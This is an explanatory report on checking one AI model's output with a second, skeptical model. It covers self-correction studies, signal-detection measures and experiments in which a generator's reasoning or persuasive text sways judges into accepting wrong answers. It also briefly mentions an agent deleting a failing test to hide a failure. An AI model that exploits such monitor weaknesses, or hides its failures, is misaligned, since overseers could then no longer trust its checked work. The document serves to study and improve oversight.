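# Checking an AI model's suggestions with a second, skeptical model, and where the check fails

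## What a skeptic model does and how its value is measured

A skeptic model is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that looks for errors in another model's output before anyone relies on it. The generator is the model that produced the output. The suggestion is the output itself, e.g. an answer, a code patch, a document or a single claim. The reasoning is the working behind the suggestion, whether a chain of thought, a justification or an earlier conversation. The skeptic can come from a different company, or it can be a second copy of the generator with different instructions. Other names for the skeptic in papers are verifier, judge, critic, reviewer and overseer.

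If a web service logs its users out at random, a developer might ask a generator for a fix. The generator returns a twelve-line patch. A skeptic then receives the patch and the description of the fault, with an instruction to report what is wrong with the patch. It returns either a list of defects or a verdict that it found none, and the developer decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a 2026 product announcement, describes a real example. A one-line change to a live service looked routine, but the company's review agents flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

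### Self-review, voting and debate

Several other techniques also use extra model calls before settling on an answer, and papers often group them with skeptic models.

In self-review, the generator rereads its suggestion in the same conversation, with everything it wrote before the suggestion still in view, and usually rewrites it. A skeptic works in a fresh session, a new conversation that contains none of that earlier text. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, treats this as one of four kinds of independence a reviewer may have. The other three are not having reviewed the same item before, not working in a role subordinate to the generator, and being a different model.

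In voting, which researchers call self-consistency, the generator answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer. No model criticizes the answers. Voting suits questions with short answers that a program can compare, but it is of little use for a twelve-line patch, because no second attempt will match it word for word.

In debate, several instances of a model read one another's answers, criticize them and revise their own over several rounds. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared debate with voting on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems. A single answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies of the model that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.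 On this evidence, debate was a less efficient form of voting. A skeptic, by contrast, judges one suggestion and need not offer its own answer.

### Why a second checker

Anthropic's immediate reason for introducing automatic code review was the volume of code. Code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and reviewers skimmed many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that needed a close reading. After the company introduced automatic review, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for building OpenAI's reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025.

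OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human work. Both companies sell these tools, and their figures mostly record whether engineers acted on a comment. The figures don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

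People also hoped that checking a suggestion would take less computation than producing one. Finding a correct change to a program may take a wide search, whereas one well-chosen test can show that a change is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered a large share of serious faults with a small fraction of the generator's computing budget, although the test covered only faults that people had already found. The more general hope, that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it, is older than these products. The first careful tests, in which one model did both jobs, gave it little support.

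### Self-correction, before and after reasoning models

Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer for problems, and then answer again, without giving them any outside information. On arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the drop but did not eliminate it.

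Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, some of which this paper traces to flawed methods. Some experiments had used the known correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 started at 75.9% on the arithmetic set and reached 84.3% with that help, but dropped to 74.7% after two rounds without it. In another case, the first prompt had left out requirements that the review prompt then supplied. Once the first prompt stated them in full, a single attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The paper concludes that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

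*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a wider set of papers the following year and came to much the same view. It split self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it and a refinement. Models refined well when the feedback was reliable, but producing reliable feedback was the bottleneck, and the survey found no convincing success at it from prompting alone in general tasks. This is a problem for the skeptic arrangement, because the skeptic's only job is to give feedback. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are easy to check. For example, a model can verify a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time, or check whether a sentence contains five required words. Studies had found that prompting alone did not improve code, but that feedback from outside the model, such as the results of running the program,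 did.

The models in those experiments mostly predate reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer and which often recheck that working unprompted. In two 2025 studies, this rechecking seldom corrected a wrong answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues, in *First Try Matters*, marked every point at which eight such models reached a candidate answer to a mathematics problem, then examined the checking that followed. More than 90% of it confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Checking after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text the models generated and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports even weaker results for two open models. Checks that DeepSeek-R1 made after answering corrected five wrong answers,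 all by changing the format, while those of QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

Later work found more benefit from self-correction, at least for some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models and found gains on every benchmark when results were pooled across the models. The largest gains came on SAT problems, in which a solver must find values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, and a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Revision turned a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases on SAT problems, compared with up to 13.25% on the harder reasoning and knowledge tests. Google's Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five models, gained least on the reasoning tests. The paper suggests that it had less room to improve, or had already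 corrected itself on the way to its first answer.

Part of the disagreement between these studies is arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect of a revision as

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions Meta's Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it had been right 89% of the time to begin with and so had many more answers to spoil than to repair. The same two rates at a starting accuracy of 80% would have produced a gain of more than two points. Across 29 open models, automatic revision lowered accuracy in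 20 of 28 settings on those reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on arithmetic.

A skeptic that only flags suggestions loses fewer correct ones than a skeptic that discards them. If it flags a correct suggestion by mistake, somebody has to check it again, but the suggestion is still there. The value of such a skeptic depends on how often it flags correct suggestions and how often it misses wrong ones.

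### The measures and a running example

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the skeptic passes. The false rejection rate is the share of right suggestions that it flags as wrong. Similar terms can refer to opposite errors in different papers. A "false positive" in one paper is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, while a "false alarm" in another is a right answer that the overseer rejected.

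For example, a model might make 1,000 suggestions, 200 of them wrong, and a skeptic model might pass 30% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones.

| | Skeptic accepts | Skeptic flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong suggestions | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 suggestions that the skeptic accepts, 720 (92.3%) are right. Without the skeptic, 80% would be right. The difference of 12.3 percentage points is the verifier gain, a measure that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Of the 220 suggestions that the skeptic flags, 140 (63.6%) are wrong, so more than one in three of its objections are to correct suggestions.

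A skeptic that instead rejects a fifth of all suggestions at random accepts 640 right ones and 160 wrong ones. Of the 800 it accepts, 80% are right, the same share as before the check, so the gain is zero. The gain stays at zero whatever fraction the skeptic rejects, as long as it rejects right and wrong suggestions at the same rate. The share of correct verdicts is also a poor measure of a skeptic's value, because a skeptic that accepts all 1,000 suggestions gives the correct verdict on 800 of them without filtering out any wrong ones.

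Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, separates two properties that such a score combines. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that audit other models. Discriminability (d′) is how well the skeptic can tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The decision criterion (c) is the level of doubt at which the skeptic rejects a suggestion. A prompt change that makes a skeptic reject more suggestions may have made it better at telling right from wrong, or may only have lowered the level of doubt at which it rejects.

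Both quantities follow from two observed rates. Let H be the share of wrong suggestions that the skeptic flags and F the share of right ones that it flags. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the skeptic in the example H is 0.70 and F is 0.10, so that d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and c is about 0.38. A positive c belongs to a skeptic that is slow to reject. The random skeptic has equal H and F, and its d′ is zero.

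Suppose next that a harsher prompt moves the skeptic's threshold for flagging but leaves d′ unchanged. The skeptic might then flag 90% of the wrong suggestions and 30% of the right ones, with c at −0.38. It accepts 580 suggestions, of which 560 are right, and the gain rises to 16.6 points. But it also flags 240 good suggestions, up from 80, and its share of correct verdicts drops from 86% to 74%. Both measures changed even though the skeptic's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones did not. The better setting depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a wasted review.

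These formulas assume that how suspicious a suggestion looks varies as much among right suggestions as among wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal variation, which requires graded confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

The rates in the example are plausible. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line and test their own work as they go. This is self-review with tools, so the checker is not independent, but the researchers could establish whether each verdict was right by rebuilding the agent's first complete solution in a clean environment and running the official tests on it. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They rejected about 10% of the correct solutions, as the skeptic above does, and missed nearly 40% of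 the wrong ones.

Yet only 51.5% of the solutions that passed these checks were correct, compared with 92.3% in the example. Most of the gap comes from the generator. The reported averages imply that only about three in ten of the agents' first solutions were correct, while the example assumes eight in ten. The agents' checks had similar error rates and raised the share of correct solutions by more, but that share was still much lower than in the example. Deciding how far to trust a pass therefore requires knowing how often the generator is right without the check. The agents' objections were far more reliable than their passes, and 92.7% of them concerned a solution that was wrong.

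### Two conditions for success

The example assumes a skeptic that catches 70% of errors. To come near that figure in practice, the skeptic must judge the suggestion for itself and fail on different items from the generator.

A skeptic can fail to judge independently even when it is the stronger model. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) tested strong models on revising the drafts of weaker ones. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3% alone. Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when revising GPT-4o-mini's drafts and 89.9% with no draft, so the benefit came from solving the problem afresh. On programming problems the weak drafts did harm, and the strong models wrote better programs when they started from an empty stub of code. The paper considers it plausible that the draft's structure led the reviewer to repair a design it should have abandoned. These reviewers had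 to produce an answer, while a skeptic only has to deliver a verdict, but a skeptic that follows the generator's reasoning also risks reaching the same conclusion.

The gain depends on the two models failing on different items. If 150 of the 200 wrong suggestions in the example result from a misconception common to both models, the skeptic passes all 150. Even if it catches the other 50 errors and still rejects only 80 good suggestions, it accepts 870 suggestions, of which 720 are right, and the gain shrinks from 12.3 points to 2.8.

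## Why the skeptic should not see the generator's reasoning

A skeptic that starts with the generator's reasoning reads a case for the suggestion before forming its own view. Such a starting point pulls people's judgments toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Each participant first watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the true figure was higher or lower, and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which Tversky and Kahneman attributed to people starting from the number in front of them and adjusting it too little.

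Unlike the number on the wheel, a generator's reasoning may contain information, so the case for hiding that reasoning from the skeptic depends on how language models respond to arguments.

### How an argument changes the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If a skeptic reads a question, an answer and three paragraphs of competent argument for that answer before writing "correct" or "incorrect", "correct" becomes more likely, presumably because in ordinary writing such an argument is seldom followed by a statement that the claim is false. This can happen whether or not the skeptic has checked the argument.

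Some change of mind would be justified. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right, given the reasoning = odds without it × (chance of such reasoning if right ÷ chance of such reasoning if wrong)

The generator in the running example is right 80% of the time, so the odds start at 4 to 1. If it argues equally well for its right and wrong suggestions, a convincing argument should not change the skeptic's estimate. If 90% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones come with a convincing argument, such an argument multiplies the odds by 90/60, raising them to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Language models write fluently in support of false claims, so the skeptic should probably adjust its estimate only slightly, or not at all, because an argument sounds plausible. A larger adjustment is justified only if the skeptic checks the content of the reasoning.

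Developers of mathematics agents learned by trial and error to separate writing a solution from checking it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. One component writes a solution and a second looks for flaws. A third repairs solutions with minor faults, while critically flawed ones go back to the first for a new start (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*). Feng and colleagues had noticed that a model could recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing, once they separated its final output from its thinking tokens and added suitable prompts. They suggest that the model may overlook flaws at first because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long thinking trace acts as misleading support that makes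 a wrong solution more likely. The second explanation is the mechanism described above, but they leave the question open.

Aletheia scored 93% on a set of 30 olympiad-style proof problems, better than the same base model without the agent at any computing budget tested. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. These comparisons set a whole agent, with its prompts and repair loop, against a single model, so they can't show how much of the gain came from hiding the generator's reasoning from the verifier. Even with its verifier, Aletheia makes more errors than human experts do, according to a passage of the paper quoted by InfoQ (2026).

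*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an open-source proof system. A session that had written a proof tended to accept it, which the paper calls context contamination. The verifier now runs as a separate call and receives only the problem and the finished proof. In one configuration it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. The paper reports this as a false positive rate of zero, but the figure is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, not the share of wrong proofs that were accepted. Seventeen acceptances without an error are also compatible with a true error rate among accepted proofs as high as 16%. The verifier also checks citations and compares the problem statement with the original word by word, and these checks contributed to the result.

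Giving proving and checking to different agents has become common. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) lists several other mathematics systems that do this, including ProofCouncil, where an author and a critic take turns. But an experiment can isolate the effect of the generator's reasoning on the verdict only if it changes nothing else.

### Fourteen judges of image questions

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked for one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The main set had 180 proposed answers, 96 of them wrong. They showed each model the same answer several times, each time with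 different text beside it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and most of the accompanying text, in passages of 80 to 100 words. A plain justification was a defense of the answer written afterwards. A chain of thought was the reasoning the model produced while working out the answer. For each persuasive argument, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as expert endorsement, flattery or threats. The two controls were generic filler that would fit any image and a chain of thought from a different question in the same field.

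| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

When the judges could see a chain of thought, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 13.8 percentage points. The controls suggest that they became lenient because the text supported the particular answer they were judging. Extra text alone does not produce the effect, since generic filler made the judges very slightly stricter. Reasoning from another question made all 14 judges much stricter, so they were reading the text beside the answer and reacting when it plainly didn't fit.

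Persuasive technique made no difference on average. Three models rated how rhetorical the arguments were, and the ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. Threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and densely presented information lowered it by 14.4. Even an ordinary explanation makes the skeptic reject fewer wrong answers, so a developer can't solve the problem by telling the generator to write neutrally or by filtering out persuasive language.

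The explanations also led judges to accept more right answers, so the damage hardly shows in a summary score. The share of correct verdicts fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. In signal detection terms, the judges' decision criterion moved toward acceptance by 0.39 with a plain justification and by 0.45 with a chain of thought. Their mean discriminability rose by less than 0.1, which was within the margin of error.

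We can apply the same shift to the skeptic in the running example, which catches 70% of the 200 wrong suggestions and flags 10% of the 800 right ones. If its discriminability stays the same and its criterion moves by 0.39 toward acceptance, it catches 55% of the wrong suggestions and flags just under 5% of the right ones. It then passes 89 wrong suggestions instead of 60, and the verifier gain falls from 12.3 points to 9.5. Its objections become somewhat more reliable, since about 74% of them are to wrong suggestions, up from 64%.

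This result is a problem for a simple version of the argument against showing the reasoning. If the judges were just as good at telling right from wrong with the explanation as without it, then hiding it only made them stricter, and a stricter prompt might do the same. Cai and colleagues tested this with ten of the judges and the persuasive explanations. These judges rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 24.4% with one. Telling judges who saw the explanation to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rate to 30.4%, and telling them to work out an answer before judging raised it to 27.5%. Warnings that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, added about one percentage point, and asking them to summarize the explanation first made no difference.

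The individual judges also differed widely. The conservative instruction raised the rate for Google's Gemma 3-12B from 25.8% to 48.5%, above its rate without any explanation, but InternVL3.5-8B went from 12.5% to 11.5%. Leaving the explanation out also led the ten judges to reject more right answers, 22.5% compared with 14.3% under the conservative instruction. Calculated from these averaged rates, d′, which measures how well the judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones, is between 0.5 and 0.6 in every case, so neither the instructions nor hiding the explanation made them better at it.

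The better reason to hide the generator's reasoning is to keep control of the skeptic's threshold. Anyone who tunes a skeptic chooses how many wasted reviews to tolerate for each error caught. If the skeptic sees the explanation, its threshold depends partly on what the generator wrote. A plain justification shifted the criterion by almost nothing for some judges and by as much as 1.01 for others, so a strictness setting that suits one skeptic would fail with another. When shown a plausible explanation, a judge also accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

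Two judges did not become more lenient when shown a plain justification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with one. Generic filler raised its rate by the same small amount, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 38.5% and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but more than half of that improvement also appeared with generic filler, which contains no useful information. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday photographs, a plain justification lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.5% to 90.8%. The average for the 12 judges tested on that set fell much further, from 73.0% to 57.5%.

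A persuasive explanation can mislead a judge even on a question it answers correctly on its own. Many of the main questions were hard for the judges, who could answer only 52.1% on average, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these correctly when asked directly, yet persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all the easy questions correctly, and its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points.

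The experiment ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the judges did little reasoning of their own. Six open models repeated the task with an instruction to reason step by step before the verdict. The explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers, by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale instead of about 14. The effect was largest, at 20 to 23 points, when the explanation and the answer arrived as one continuous response, which is how a chatbot normally delivers them. Longer reasoning by a stronger model may offer more protection, but the experiment did not test this.

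### Factual questions and stronger judges

Other evidence suggests that a strong skeptic can use the reasoning to find errors. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection and got 23.2% right. Ten models then judged the answers, first without Qwen3-8B's reasoning and then with it.

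When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, the wrong answers it accepted rose from 38.2% to 65.8% of all answers once it could see the reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure fell from 22.0% to 5.8%. The false acceptance rate used in this report is instead the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
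|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, although not consistently. Their results show no sign that seeing the reasoning made any of the three strong judges better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude's share of correct verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, and on such a set any judge that becomes more suspicious will tend to score better. Claude's d′, a signal-detection measure of how well a judge separates right from wrong, works out at about 1.9 without the reasoning and 1.6 with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o also had slightly lower d′ with the reasoning. The set had only 116 right answers, so these small falls could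 be chance. The wording of the task may have encouraged suspicion, since a judge had to say "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

Claude's rates without the reasoning happen to be very close to those of the skeptic in the running example. If its rates with the reasoning carried over to those 1,000 suggestions, it would pass only 15 wrong ones instead of 57, but it would flag 352 of the 800 right ones instead of 76. Its share of correct verdicts would drop from 87% to 63%. A skeptic that flags this many suggestions looks good when the generator is usually wrong, but it flags more right suggestions as the generator improves.

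One cause of the extra rejections is that bad reasoning can lead to a good answer. Tu and colleagues point out that developers mostly train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right. A flawed argument therefore does not show that the conclusion is false, and a skeptic is wrong to reject an answer just because it finds a slip in the generator's working.

The strong judges lost their advantage when a stronger generator wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly. Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it didn't see the reasoning and 63% when it did. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 17% to 87%. Claude also rejected more of the right answers, so it had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more lenient. Its share of correct verdicts fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues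 suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked highly plausible and well organized even when it was wrong. If so, a skeptic that copes well with one generator's reasoning may fail when the developer upgrades the generator.

A further test shows how much the look of the reasoning matters. The researchers added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit in days, to reasoning by Qwen3-8B, leaving its argument and answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start, and to 39.2% when they came at the end.

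Seeing the reasoning can make a judge less accurate in mathematics too, although it raised accuracy on grade-school problems. On those, Qwen3-8B gave the correct verdict 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% of the time with it. However, 94.0% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well, and Qwen3-8B accepted 99.0% of them when it saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues also assembled 140 harder answers, half of them wrong. On this set, the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 53% to 84% and lowered its share of correct verdicts.

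These judges also had to give their verdicts without writing out any reasoning of their own. Even so, the results weaken the idea that a capable skeptic can safely read everything the generator writes. The generator's reasoning may make the skeptic too credulous or too harsh, depending on the judge, the generator and even the order of the sentences.

### When the steps are the suggestion

When a user asks for a proof, a financial model, a legal argument or a long calculation, the steps are part of the suggestion, and the skeptic should see all of them. Without the steps, the skeptic could only solve the problem again from the beginning. Only the generator's exploratory thinking should be hidden, meaning its abandoned attempts, its remarks about why an approach looked promising, and its assurances that a step is sound.

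An and colleagues' verifier reads the complete proof but not the prover's reasoning or intermediate attempts. Another system, Danus, keeps a growing graph of claims that its verifier has approved. *Stellar Colosseum* describes each entry as holding the claim, its proof and the earlier claims it depends on. A later checker needs all three to follow the logic.

For the patch meant to stop random logouts, the skeptic should get the changed lines, the surrounding code, the fault report and the test results, but not the generator's account of how it found the cause. Comments inside the code are harder to classify. A comment that a lock makes the session refresh safe needs checking, because it will stay in the code base and future engineers will rely on it, but it is also an argument for the patch. A reasonable compromise is to strip new comments for the first reading and restore them for a second.

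Hiding too much from the skeptic causes a different kind of error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an automatic checker that failed three times to validate a valid proof by Aletheia because the problem left an assumption of linearity implicit. When the researchers supplied the assumption and a sketch of a reference solution, the checker still raised two objections. It raised one because it had found a different version of a series expansion in the literature and took the difference for an error, but it later correctly withdrew that objection. The case shows that a skeptic can go wrong when it lacks a convention that specialists take for granted. It doesn't show whether the assumption or the sketch helped, because the researchers supplied both at once.

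Assumptions, definitions and constraints belong in the task description, even if the generator wrote them first. The person who sets up the check can copy them as bare statements ("the service runs on a single server") and leave out any sentence that uses them to argue for the answer. The skeptic should also be allowed to dispute them, because a false assumption is a common reason for a wrong suggestion.

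The checker needs to read the generator's reasoning when judging what the generator intended, because the reasoning is evidence of intent. For example, it may help show whether an agent deleted a failing test by accident or to hide the failure.

### Earlier forms of blind checking

Forensic science adopted blind checks after some public failures. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The examiners who verified the match knew that a colleague had already declared it. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron later used the case in an experiment, reported in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier in ordinary casework, and said that these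 were the prints from the Mayfield error. Four no longer called the pair a match. The sample was tiny, but each expert was judging the same prints as before.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues set out one response, linear sequential unmasking, in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). The examiner analyzes the mark from the crime scene and documents what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can then revise the first analysis, within limits, but has to record any changes.

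Breast cancer screening is a more routine precedent. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. Some programs hide the first radiologist's opinion from the second, and others leave it visible. Blinding takes some organization in a clinic or laboratory, where colleagues share files and talk, but it takes almost no organization with a language model because the developer can just leave out the generator's reasoning.

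In 2023, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta proposed *Chain-of-Verification*, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, answers them and then revises. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, a test question might be where she was born. In one version the model answers the questions with its draft in view, while in the "factored" version it answers each in a separate prompt without the draft, to keep it from repeating its own false statements. The factored version did better. In short biographies by Llama 65B, a form of the method that also explicitly compared the draft with the new answers raised a factual accuracy score from 55.9 to 71.4. The model was reviewing its own work and is now very old, but separate questions remain a convenient way to check a document with many small claims.

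### Judging first, reading the reasoning afterwards

A procedure in stages can make use of the reasoning without letting it shape the first verdict:

1. The skeptic receives the task, its assumptions and any source material. If the task has a short answer, it solves the task before it sees the suggestion.
2. It receives the suggestion without the reasoning, gives a verdict with a level of confidence and names the specific fault, if it finds one. A program stores this record where the skeptic can't alter it.
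3. It receives the reasoning and gives a second verdict.
4. The program logs every change between the two verdicts, along with the sentence or fact that the skeptic gives as its cause.

Most of the evidence for this order is indirect. Cai and colleagues and Tu and colleagues compared verdicts with and without reasoning, but did not test showing the reasoning at a later stage. Telling the judge to answer the question first had a weak effect, a rise from 24.4% to 27.5%, but this instruction was one sentence added to a prompt that already contained the explanation. The prompt also told the judge to output only its verdict, which left it little room to work out an answer. That test differs from having a skeptic write out its own answer before it sees the suggestion, and the better support for doing so comes, so far, from forensic practice and Chain-of-Verification.

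To solve the problem first, the skeptic may need as much computation as the generator did, and it may get the answer wrong. A skeptic that can solve only half of the problems, like the average judge of the main image questions, would reject many right answers if it rejected every answer that differed from its own. A mismatch should therefore prompt a closer look rather than automatic rejection. When answers are short, a program can compare them. On the easy image questions, the judges knew 93.2% of the answers but rejected only 84% of the wrong ones even when they saw no explanation, so some judges accepted an answer that contradicted the one they would have given.

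The skeptic can't always produce an answer in advance. For the twelve-line patch, it could list the likely cause of the logouts and the conditions a correct fix must meet, then check the patch against that list. For a claim that is either true or false, it can argue both sides. Luong and Mirrokni mention balanced prompting, in which the user asks for a proof or a refutation in the same prompt so that the model doesn't just try to confirm the claim.

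The third stage raises a smaller problem of the same kind. If it takes place in the same conversation, the skeptic can see its first verdict, which may anchor the second. This is tolerable when the aim is to protect the first verdict. If the aim is to measure how much the reasoning sways the skeptic, the third stage should be a separate call that includes the suggestion and the reasoning but not the first verdict. A program should then compare the two verdicts.

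Some verdicts will change for no good reason. In the image experiment, judges accepted 10% of the wrong answers they had earlier called "definitely incorrect" when generic filler appeared beside them, so only acceptances above that rate can be attributed to a plausible explanation. A developer needs a similar baseline to interpret the log, and can get one by running the second stage twice on a sample of suggestions and counting how often the verdict differs.

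To decide whether the third stage is worth keeping, a developer can run it on suggestions whose correctness is known and check how the skeptic's verdicts change. On Natural Questions, the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept wrong answers that it had rightly rejected, and these cases made up 34.0% of all answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 they made up only 0.6%, while in 16.6% of cases Claude went from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it. Results like Qwen3-8B's are grounds for dropping the third stage, while results like Claude's show that the reasoning exposes real errors. Even then, the developer would still have to count the right answers that the skeptic went from accepting to rejecting.

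Without such a sample, it is safer to treat new objections and withdrawn ones differently. A new objection prompted by the reasoning can go forward like any other if it concerns the suggestion and not just the argument for it. A withdrawn objection needs a reason that someone can confirm outside the generator's text. Suppose the skeptic rejects the logout patch because two requests could refresh the same session at once, but according to the generator's reasoning, the server handles each user's requests one at a time. If the server's configuration confirms this, the skeptic was missing a fact and should withdraw the objection. If the only counterargument is that a collision is unlikely in practice, the objection stands.

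## Starting a fresh session and hiding who wrote the suggestion

A skeptic that works inside the generator's conversation is not an independent check, even if the generator's reasoning has been deleted. Suppose the developer with the logout problem hides the model's explanation, keeps the chat open and types "now find what is wrong with this patch". A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with markers showing which passages came from the user and which from the model. The patch is still marked as the model's own, and the text still contains earlier decisions, such as an agreement an hour before that the fault was in the session refresh.

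The conversation is also long. Anthropic warns in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that one debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens and that the model's performance degrades as its context fills. Song (2026) estimates in *Cross-Context Review* that an ordinary working session uses 50,000 tokens or more, while a review of the finished product alone uses about 5,000.

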